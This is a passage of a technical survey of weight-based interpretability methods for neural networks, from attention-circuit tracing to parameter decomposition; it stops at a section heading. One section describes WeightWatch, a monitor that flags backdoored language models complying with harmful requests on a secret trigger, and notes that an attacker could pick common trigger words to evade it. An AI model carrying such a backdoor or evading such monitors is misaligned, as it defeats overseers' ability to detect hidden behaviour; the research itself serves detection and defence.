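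composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues got a different result when they split the earlier head into rank-one pieces, one for each singular direction. One piece of S-inhibition head 8.6 matched name mover 9.9 far better than the others, scoring five standard deviations above the average piece. The researchers call such a connection a low-rank communication channel.

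Deleting the best-matching piece from one S-inhibition head generally cut the name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with different amounts of a single write direction made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence at one end of the scale and the second name at the other, whichever name was the right answer. The channel therefore carries a name's position, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by patching whole heads.

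The same mechanism helps explain GPT-2's failures on another task, recalling an item from a list. The model marks the items' positions in a three-dimensional space, which becomes crowded as the list grows. Intervening in that space often raised accuracy by more than 20%. But Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel between previous-token heads and the induction heads that use their output as keys.

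A score computed from weights can't show which channel a particular prompt uses. The singular value of a rank-one piece cancels out of the composition score, so the score depends only on how strongly the later matrix reads the piece's write direction. With W as the later matrix, a piece scores 0.95 if it writes along the stronger direction and 0.32 if it writes along the weaker one. But in the table above, the weaker direction supplies all the net support.

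### Tracing an attention score backward

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, let the prompt choose the directions. Their method, singular vector tracing, starts from a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token:

1. Split the attention score into its 64 terms.
2. Discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms, all positive, are the signal.
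3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal's directions at each of the two tokens. For each token, keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total.
4. Repeat the process for each of those heads that is itself attending mainly to one token.

The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. On one prompt, head 8.6 had a score of 28.1 and put about 83% of its attention on one token. It used mostly the same six or so directions across 256 prompts. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one direction, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. These counts leave out positive terms that negative ones offset, and Franco and Crovella suspect their rule still lets through some noise.

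This filtering made S-inhibition head 8.6 stand out from the many earlier heads that otherwise appeared to contribute to the name movers. When Franco and Crovella traced back from all three name movers and kept the most frequent connections, they recovered 69% of the heads in the known circuit, but only 52% of the heads they found belong to it. Some of the extra heads may play a real role. Head 2.8, for instance, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

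To test each connection, they subtracted its signal from the stream or added a second copy. Removing the signal lowered the decision score for almost every connection they tested, and adding it raised the score. The edits were tiny. When they changed only the later head's input, the cosine similarity between the old and new stream vectors was generally above 0.999.

Franco and Crovella (2025) then stated the goal more exactly in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They defined attention-causal communication (ACC) as the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. Softmax makes these sets hard to calculate because a token's attention depends on every other token's score, so they used a linear substitute called relative attention, which is the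 token's score minus the average score of the others.

Relative attention is always positive when a token gets more than an equal share of attention, but it can also be positive when the token gets almost none. Suppose one token scores 3, another scores 9 and eight others score 0. The other nine scores average 1, so the first token's relative attention is 3 − 1 = 2, although softmax gives it only 0.2% of the attention. An explanation built on relative attention can therefore include components that the real attention doesn't depend on.

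### Removing signals until attention falls

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, works with the softmax itself. For a head that attends from one token to another, it has four steps:

1. Split the stream at one of the tokens into what each earlier component wrote, and split each of those outputs along the head's singular directions. Every pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal, like a cell in the table above.
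2. Use integrated gradients to score each candidate's contribution to the attention weight. The path scales all the attention scores up from zero together. A candidate gets credit for raising the attended token's score by more than it raises the attention-weighted average over all the tokens.
3. Remove the candidate with the highest score and recompute the attention. Continue down the list until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
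4. Record the removed candidates as the signals that caused the attention.

The method runs these steps separately for the attending and attended sides. On the attended side, it removes a candidate by removing what that component wrote along that direction at every token the head could attend to. The trace starts at components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backward through the heads that supplied signals. The method needs only one forward pass and no second prompt. In models with rotary position encoding, it needs only one decomposition per head because it applies the rotations to the token vectors and leaves the QK matrix fixed.

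The threshold is a constant, between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of available tokens. In the small example, suppose the head can attend to ten tokens and the other nine have scores of 0. The token with a score of 3 then gets 69% of the attention, and a constant of 2.5 gives a threshold of 25%. Removing B's +6 lowers the score to −3 and the attention to 0.6%, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with a single signal.

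This trace is small partly because the search stops early. Removing B's other contribution, +3, would by itself have lowered the attention to 10%, also below the threshold, but the trace omits it. A trace is one set of signals whose removal is enough to bring the attention below the threshold, and other signals may be just as necessary. The search does handle redundancy well when either of two signals could keep the attention high, because it has to remove both.

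ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC. These are averages per prompt:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
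| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Removing the selected signals still ends the attention in each case, so many parts of the larger graphs were unnecessary for the traced attention. Lower thresholds give larger graphs, though, and Franco and colleagues chose their threshold by looking at where unusually high attention weights begin.

Most signals used only one singular direction, which makes them easier to describe. A language model read the passages where a signal was strongest and wrote a short description, and a judge model then tried to use that description to tell such passages from random ones. The judge did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a weak test, and the judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders.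 Gemma-2 2B, the largest model, had the lowest share of interpretable signals, but three models from different families can't establish a trend with size.

### The same head with different inputs

Finding a separate circuit for each prompt lets researchers check whether a model always does a task the same way. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their shared connections and singular directions. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the indirect-object task fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia's circuits instead clustered by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

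The signals suggest how the two clusters in GPT-2 differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word, and name mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, that signal doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure. A list of important heads would include 9.9 in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

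In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by the prompt's language (English, Spanish, French or Portuguese). The languages largely shared the same heads, but some of the heads' signals were specific to a language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and circuit distance. That figure comes from only six pairs of languages, so it is suggestive at best.

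### From attention to the answer

ACC++ tests each signal by its effect on one head's attention. But a signal could be essential to a name mover's attention and still barely change the model's output, because the backup heads can take over.

On the indirect-object task, Franco and colleagues found that removing sets of selected signals substantially changed performance, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. This is good evidence that many of the selected signals matter to the answer on that task, but the researchers didn't test every connection in every trace.

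The traces also leave out some of the computation. They show why a head attended to a token, but they don't follow the information the head copied from that token through its OV matrix. When an MLP wrote a signal, the trace doesn't identify what caused the MLP to write it. In factual recall, which relies heavily on MLPs, the missing part could be the one that supplied the fact.

### Learning which directions to keep

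Another approach tests directions by their effect on the output from the start. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad and colleagues applied mask learning to the singular directions of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. Training minimises

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × (sum of the masks).

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping directions. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a low mask takes its input mostly from a corrupted prompt. In the QK matrices, the mask only shrinks the direction, because mixing in a second prompt would superimpose two attention patterns that the softmax can't separate.

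They trained masks for three tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing "he" or "she", and predicting a number larger than one earlier in the sentence.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model | Accuracy, masked and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Gendered pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% | 0.75, 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% | Not reported |

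On the greater-than task, the retained directions roughly preserve the distribution of answers but don't reliably preserve the model's decision. The masked model's prediction matched the full model's on only a third of the prompts, even though the divergence was about the same as on the indirect-object task. This may be partly because a prompt can have many correct answers, so a small change in probabilities can change which number ranks first. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the new predictions were still correct.

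Ahmad and colleagues also looked inside name mover 9.6 and described three of its directions:

- The strongest responds to the first token of the text, with values 20–25 times larger than on later tokens.
- The 7th separates names, which average +3.5, from action words such as "went", which average −4.4.
- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

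Calling the head a "name mover" hides this variety. But the descriptions are based on when each direction is active, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. The strongest direction seems to have a generic role, like the strongest directions in GPT-2's MLPs and in VGG-16.

The causal evidence is stronger for the pronoun task. Changing the strength of a direction that favours "he" or "she" flipped the model's pronoun every time. This shows that the direction can control the pronoun, but not that it normally determines which one the model chooses.

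A mask can also select only among the directions that the SVD supplies. In the small network, suppose a task depends on unit 1 alone, so we want to keep the top row of W and delete the bottom row. With masks m₁ and m₂ on the two singular directions, the bottom row becomes

(4.5m₁ − 0.5m₂, 4.5m₁ + 0.5m₂),

which is zero only if both masks are zero, and that deletes the top row too. The masks therefore can't isolate unit 1, even though it is a simple part of the network. If the directions a real model uses lie between its singular directions, a mask will have to keep several of them to capture one. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the directions move slightly during training, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) learns query and key pieces instead of using fixed singular vectors.

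The results are also limited to small models and to short tasks with answers that a researcher can state in advance. The mask experiments used only GPT-2 small, and the largest model in the ACC++ experiments was Gemma-2 2B, which is far smaller than current leading models.

### Directions added by fine-tuning

In somewhat larger models, singular directions have been useful for the narrower task of detecting whether a behaviour added by fine-tuning is active on a given input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and decomposes the difference for each matrix. The write directions with the largest singular values are those along which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. The paper's method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 from the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in each layer. It then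 measures the cosine similarity between every token's activations and each direction, records the range on ordinary conversations, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In seven of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 99.8% of the conversations that contained the trigger. In the other two it flagged 93.3% and 66.7%. It falsely flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They attribute the worst result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. They got much better results with different words. An attacker who knew about the monitor could presumably choose common words to evade it.

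WeightWatch also monitored conversations for questions on topics that developers had trained models to forget. It flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of those involving harmful content in another, but only 36.2% of those on hazardous biology and computer security in a third. In that third model, intervening on the directions restored 77% of the original performance on the biology test. The directions therefore helped hide the knowledge, even though the monitor missed most of the questions about it.

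When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Subtraction removes what the two models share, so the strongest remaining directions are more likely to reflect the new training. The directions that Gentile and colleagues found in CLIP's weight differences fit this pattern.

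The same directions can reveal behaviors nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. It mentioned emoji in 26 descriptions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

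This kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations it examines. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to avoid that limit by translating the write directions into words. It first carries each direction forward to the final layer. This should help with early layers, where projecting a direction straight onto the vocabulary predicts little. The method could in principle find a backdoor without an example of the trigger.

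All of these methods look at the strongest directions, but a change may not be concentrated there. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and found that the top ten singular values accounted for only 10–19% of the squared difference in each layer. A monitor that tracks the 20 strongest directions in each matrix could therefore miss a new behaviour that lies among the weaker ones.

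A concentrated difference also doesn't prove that someone has subtracted the right base model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured how widely weight differences spread over their singular directions, where lower values mean more concentration. Random noise scored 0.336 and a real fine-tuning update scored 0.080. The difference between two unrelated checkpoints scored 0.077, almost the same as the real update.

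## Other ways to factorise a network

The SVD is one way to write a matrix as a sum of simple terms, and we can apply such methods to matrices other than the weights. The choice of matrix determines what the terms describe. The terms of a weight matrix are parts of the network and stay the same on every input. The terms of an activation matrix, which has one column per input, are patterns that recur when the network runs. The terms of a matrix of derivatives describe how the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights.

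### Bilinear layers

ReLU gets in the way of an exact account based on weights, because the effect of one singular direction depends on whether the others keep a unit active. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers that avoid the problem by using multiplication as their only nonlinearity. Two matrices, W and V, read the same input, and each hidden unit multiplies the two results:

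h = (w · x)(v · x),

where w and v are the unit's rows in W and V. This is a gated MLP without a nonlinear function on the gate.

A class's score is the sum of the hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight p. Collecting the weights into one matrix gives

score = xᵀQx, where Q is the sum of p × wvᵀ over the units.

Every term in this expression multiplies two inputs together, which makes it a quadratic form. The entries of Q at (i, j) and (j, i) multiply the same two inputs, so only their average matters and we can make Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e, directions that it stretches or flips without turning, and each has a real eigenvalue λ. In terms of these,

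score = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input that raises the class's score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The sum is exact on every input, and finding the patterns takes no data. Subtracting a rival class's output weights from the class's own before building Q gives the same kind of decomposition for a decision score.

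To make the small network bilinear, we can replace ReLU with multiplication by a matrix V with rows (2, 3) and (1, 1). On x = (2, −1) both rows of V give 1, so the hidden activations are still (6, 3) and the score is still 3. In general:

- unit 1 computes 3x₁(2x₁ + 3x₂) = 6x₁² + 9x₁x₂
- unit 2 computes (4x₁ + 5x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = 4x₁² + 9x₁x₂ + 5x₂²

The score is the difference, 2x₁² − 5x₂². Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and −5, and they contribute +8 and −5 on x. Both units compute 9x₁x₂, which cancels in the difference. The units' own contributions, +6 and −3, don't show this cancellation. The inputs (−2, 1) and (2, −1) get the same score because squaring removes the sign.

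Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to read handwritten digits, and the networks reached about 98% accuracy. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a few were far from zero, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Separately trained networks learned similar patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between their top eigenvectors.

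The patterns can also explain single classifications. One badly drawn 5 got about equal support for 5, 6 and 8, and the network chose correctly because the negative eigenvectors opposed 5 the least. The network mistook a 2 for a 7 because its straight top stroke and steep slanted line matched the main pattern for 7 better than the more curved patterns for 2.

In a test with a known answer, the network had learned to output "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decision score had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the hidden picture. Earlier researchers solved the same puzzle on a conventional network, but they needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint.

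The main limit is that most current models aren't bilinear. Pearce and colleagues converted a language model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function during fine-tuning. Its loss was then 2.217, compared with 2.168 after ordinary fine-tuning. Depth is also a problem, because a second bilinear layer would multiply inputs four at a time, and a single quadratic form could no longer describe the score. In their language models, they therefore explained one layer at a time and used features from sparse autoencoders as the outputs to explain. Two eigenvectors approximated most of these features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active, but the features themselves were learned from data.

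### Sparse factors of a weight matrix

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, factorise the weights of existing models. A singular direction usually has a nonzero entry for every coordinate it could read or write, so a circuit of a few singular directions can still involve thousands of connections. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) instead approximates a matrix as a product,

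W ≈ AB,

in which both factors contain many zeros. Between A and B sits a row of new units, each of which reads and writes only some of the coordinates. For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the method looks for the factors that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on sample text.

The SVD of the small network's W has two terms, each with a read and a write direction, and these directions contain eight nonzero numbers in total. Splitting W into its rows also gives two terms, but they contain only five nonzero numbers: 1 and 3 for the first row, and 1, 4 and 5 for the second.

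Yan and colleagues tested SWD on the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 small. After fitting to 16,384 tokens, factors with half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix raised the model's loss by 0.0009. A Transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP matrix using sparsely active features, took about two million tokens to reach similar accuracy. At closely matched loss, SWD needed fewer connections than the Transcoder to preserve or disrupt behaviour on all four tasks they tried, including the indirect-object task.

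On the task of predicting a larger number, a sparser version of SWD kept the full task score with 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for the Transcoder. The SWD circuit is equivalent to about 16 units of average size, with some 770 connections each, and the Transcoder circuit to 48 features with 3,840 connections each. The SWD circuit is 15 times smaller mostly because each unit has fewer connections, and partly because there are fewer units. The comparison somewhat favours SWD, since this version raised the model's loss by 0.0083, against 0.0005 for the Transcoder.

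Another version of SWD fitted the factors to the weights alone, without using any text. On a task about completing code documentation, three of its units retained 96.2% of the task score, while the larger-number task took 256 units to retain 98.6%. Unlike the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's scores, these percentages don't subtract the score with no units kept. The other layers also keep running normally, so a circuit may be tiny partly because the task hardly depends on this matrix.

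The factors are not unique, and Yan and colleagues caution that the units can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries. The number of connections also depends on the residual stream's coordinates, as does the role of a single weight. Approximation errors also accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, but a circuit in the fine-tuned model is further removed from the original weights.

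### Patterns in activations

To factorise activations, we first run the network on many inputs and put the results in a matrix H, with one column per image patch or token. The factorisation is

H ≈ ZY,

where each column of Z is a pattern across the units, and Y records how strongly each pattern is present in each input. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) compares the common constraints on these factors. Principal component analysis makes the patterns perpendicular, clustering gives each input exactly one pattern, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either factor. Without negative numbers, patterns can only add to each other and never cancel, which encourages them to correspond to parts of a whole.

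NMF suits image classifiers that use ReLU because their ReLU activations are never negative. In 2023, Fel and colleagues used it in CRAFT, a method that explains a classifier's decisions through recurring visual concepts. In other work on images, NMF has isolated parts such as eyes and noses.

Activations in language models are often negative, which rules out NMF. Semi-NMF lets the patterns contain negative numbers and requires only the strengths in Y to be non-negative. To explain a new input, one keeps the patterns fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best rebuild its activations, usually with a penalty that favours using few patterns.

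*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, learning 100 to 400 patterns per layer. The method kept only the largest entries of each pattern, so each pattern is a limited group of neurons that tend to be active together. For example, patterns for the days of the week shared a core group of neurons and differed in a few others that promoted or suppressed particular days.

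A language model described each pattern from the text where it was strongest, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than 75% of the patterns matched the fitting sentences better on average. This is an easy test to pass, because any positive difference counts, but the patterns did about as well as features from much larger sparse autoencoders. They were also better at steering the model's text toward the described concept.

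This kind of factorisation can hide what individual units do. In the small network, the hidden activations are (6, 3) on x and (3, 0) on x′. The patterns (2, 1) and (1, 0) fit them exactly, the first with strength 3 on x and the second with strength 3 on x′. The first pattern therefore contributes the whole score on x, which is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. This attribution is complete, but it hides that unit 1 supports the answer and unit 2 opposes it. The units themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would fit equally well as patterns.

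The patterns identify what the hidden layer represents, and multiplying them by the output weights shows what they contribute to the output. Neither calculation uses W, so neither shows which input weights made the neurons active. Barez and colleagues add that few systematic, large-scale studies have compared semi-NMF with sparse autoencoders on language models.

### A linear map for one output

A Jacobian is a matrix containing the slope of each output number with respect to each input number. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly. On x, both units in the small network's hidden layer are active, so the layer's Jacobian is W. On x′, unit 2 is off, so the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and its SVD has only one direction, with strength 3. The singular directions therefore describe the computation on a particular input, including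 which units were off.

Transformers need an extra step because their Jacobians don't reproduce the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds three things at the values they take on the prompt: the attention weights, the divisors in normalisation, and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function. What remains is linear, with one matrix J for each input token:

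final vector = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + …,

where the x's are the token embeddings. With 32-bit numbers, the sum matched the model's real final vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". Each matrix had only a few large singular values. The strongest write directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "one", and the read directions to "bridge", "Marin", "is" and some unrelated words. Golden also applied the method to each layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the words were unintelligible in early layers, then related to bridges in general, and later to places around San Francisco, before the model predicted "Golden".

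The close numerical match is weaker evidence than it looks, because infinitely many matrices turn a given vector into a given output. Golden's matrix differs from the others in what is held fixed to compute it. Holding the attention weights and gates fixed gives no credit to whatever determined them, although Jantsch and colleagues ranked heads and neurons best when the attention weights and gates got most of the credit. Golden must also compute new matrices for each prompt, because the attention weights and gates change with the prompt.

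### Directions in the space of weights

We can also take derivatives with respect to the weights. In the small network, the gradient for the weights 3, 0, 4 and 5 is (2, −1, −2, 1) on x but (1, −1, 0, 0) on x′, where unit 2 is off. If a network uses different parts of its weights for different inputs, the gradients from many inputs should be combinations of a limited set of recurring directions.

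*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) looks for those directions with a method called L3D. The method takes the gradient of the distance between the network's outputs on one input and on another, randomly chosen input, instead of the gradient of a decision score. It then trains two maps, one that converts each gradient into strengths along a set of learned directions and another that rebuilds the gradient from the strongest 10%. Each learned direction is a pattern of changes to the weights, which the paper calls a subnetwork.

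L3D worked well on small networks with known structure. One network mixed ten inputs through five hidden units, so the computations for different inputs had to share weights. L3D found ten subnetworks, one for each input, and the mixing coefficients calculated from them accounted for 92% of the variance in the true coefficients. In a network trained to square its inputs, moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed a single output.

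The results on real models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues split an attention block of a small story-writing model into 100 subnetworks, and the rebuilt gradients had an error of 40%. One subnetwork mattered most after "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another after "Once upon". For a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used.

L3D's main limitation is that it relies on gradients at the current weights, so it can miss a part that matters but is saturated. Its subnetworks also have no natural size or sign. They show which way to move the weights to affect certain outputs, but unlike learned parameter components, they don't add up to the weights.

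### Splitting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separates the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally. It does this with an estimate of the loss's curvature, that is, its second derivatives, which Optimal Brain Damage also used.

For each MLP matrix W, they collect its inputs and the gradients at its outputs over about 20 million tokens. The main directions in which the inputs vary are v₁, v₂ and so on, and the main directions for the gradients are u₁, u₂ and so on. They then write the matrix as

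W = sum over all pairs i, j of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) × uᵢvⱼᵀ.

Unlike the SVD, this factorisation pairs every write direction uᵢ with every read direction vⱼ. Each pair's estimated curvature is the average squared gradient along uᵢ times the average squared input along vⱼ. The estimate is high when inputs often lie along the read direction and the loss is often sensitive to changes along the write direction.

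The loss on a single memorised passage has high curvature, because a small change to certain weights ruins the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over a large dataset makes those directions look flat, while directions that many inputs share keep their curvature. Removing the flattest pairs should therefore damage recitation most.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B by editing three layers. They compared the edit with removing small singular values and with applying a mask to individual weights, which they trained to make the model forget specific passages.

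| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Remove low-curvature pairs | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Remove small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Learned mask on single weights | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit was much better than the mask at removing quotations it had not targeted, but a plain SVD did almost as well without gradients. The curvature edit's advantage over SVD was clearer in two other comparisons. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the SVD edit. In an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels, the curvature edit restored the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% for SVD.

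The edit to the 7-billion-parameter model affected skills other than recitation. Accuracy was 95–106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 74–86% on questions answered from memory, and 66–74% on arithmetic. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues don't know whether arithmetic suffers because the model memorised the sums or because precise calculation needs rarely used directions. The ranking can't show which explanation is right for a particular sum, since it comes from averages over a dataset. A direction that was essential to one answer can rank near the bottom if few other inputs use it.

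## Splitting the parameters into learned pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that matter for only some inputs. It trains a set of pieces that add up to the network's weights and tries to make the output for each input depend on as few pieces as possible. The split depends on how the output changes when pieces are missing. The SVD also writes a weight matrix as a sum, but it doesn't account for what the rest of the network does with the result.

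### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines a parameter component, or piece, by four requirements. Each rules out a useless decomposition that would satisfy the other three.

First, the pieces must sum to the original weights. Otherwise, we could train a different network to give the same answers and split that one instead.

Second, any one input should need only a few pieces. W is the sum of two copies of W/2, but this split is useless because every input that produces a score needs both copies. Splitting W into its rows works better. The score on x = (2, −1) needs both rows, but on x′ = (1, −1) unit 2 is off, so removing the bottom row leaves the score at 3. Removing the bottom row also leaves the score at 3 on (1, −2). The singular directions do worse on that input, because removing the stronger one raises the score to 4.5 and removing the weaker one lowers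 it to 0.

The best split depends on the inputs. If only one of the two input numbers were nonzero at a time, the columns of W would be better pieces than the rows, because an input of (1, 0) needs both rows but only the first column.

Third, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. This rules out a lookup table. Suppose we invent one piece for x, with top row (1.5, 0), and another for x′, with top row (0, −3), both with zeros in the bottom row. Each gives the correct score of 3 on its own input. A third piece contains whatever is left of W, so the three sum to W. Each input needs only one piece, but the pieces have nothing to do with how the network works. They fail the third requirement because, on x, restoring the piece for x′ raises the score from 3 to 6.

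Fourth, each piece must be simple. Otherwise, the whole network could count as one piece and meet the other three requirements, because it sums to the original weights, every input needs only that piece, and there are no other pieces to remove.

### Two pieces that cancel

Removing all the seemingly unneeded pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same can miss important pieces whose contributions cancel. Suppose the score on some input is 3, including +4 from piece A and −4 from piece B. Removing both leaves the score at 3, so this joint test would class both as unneeded. But removing A alone gives −1 and reverses the decision, while removing B alone gives 7. Under the third requirement, both pieces are therefore important on this input.

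The difference matters when we combine explanations. Suppose a second input uses B but not A. The joint test would explain the first input with neither piece and the second with B. The merged explanation keeps B but not A, so the first input's score falls to −1 and the answer is wrong, even though each explanation worked separately. The third requirement prevents this because any set containing every piece that is important on an input must work on that input, and the merged set contains the important pieces for both.

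Many circuit methods use the weaker test. A learned mask, for example, is usually judged by the output when the search replaces all the rejected parts together. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that this casts doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks that most other methods find. Those circuits are still sufficient for the behaviour under the replacement values used in the search, but the search provides little evidence that the rejected parts were idle or that circuits for different prompts can be merged.

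Some circuit researchers have used stricter tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, searched for attention heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently.

### Choosing pieces by their gradients

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of three methods in January 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each piece can span every weight matrix in the network. Training repeats these steps:

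1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. Keep the pieces with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, and run the network again with only their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the pieces to reduce three losses.

The losses correspond to three of the four requirements:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the pieces.
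- The minimality loss is the distance between the original output and the output from the selected pieces.
- The simplicity loss adds up the singular values of the selected pieces, each raised to a power below 1. This favours pieces with few singular directions in few layers.

APD has no loss for the third requirement, since it always removes all the unselected pieces together.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models, which are networks small enough for researchers to have a good idea of what the right pieces are. One is the toy model of superposition, which compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

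output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Most inputs are zero at any time, and a column of W matters only when its input is nonzero, so the five columns are the natural pieces. The SVD can't find all five, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions. APD found all five, but the pieces were about 10% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss shrank them.

A second toy model has 100 inputs and 50 neurons. For each input xᵢ, it learns to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so it seems to compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. APD found a piece for each of the 100 inputs. Removing half the pieces barely changed the output if the pieces for the active inputs stayed, but errors were large when those were removed too. However, some pieces also helped compute the output for a second input, and this was more common when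 the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

Several problems made APD impractical for larger networks. Each piece takes as much memory as the whole network, so 100 pieces take 100 times as much. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients can also be misleading, for example when a unit saturates. If APD selects the wrong pieces because of this, training then changes those pieces so that they perform the computation.

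### Removing random amounts

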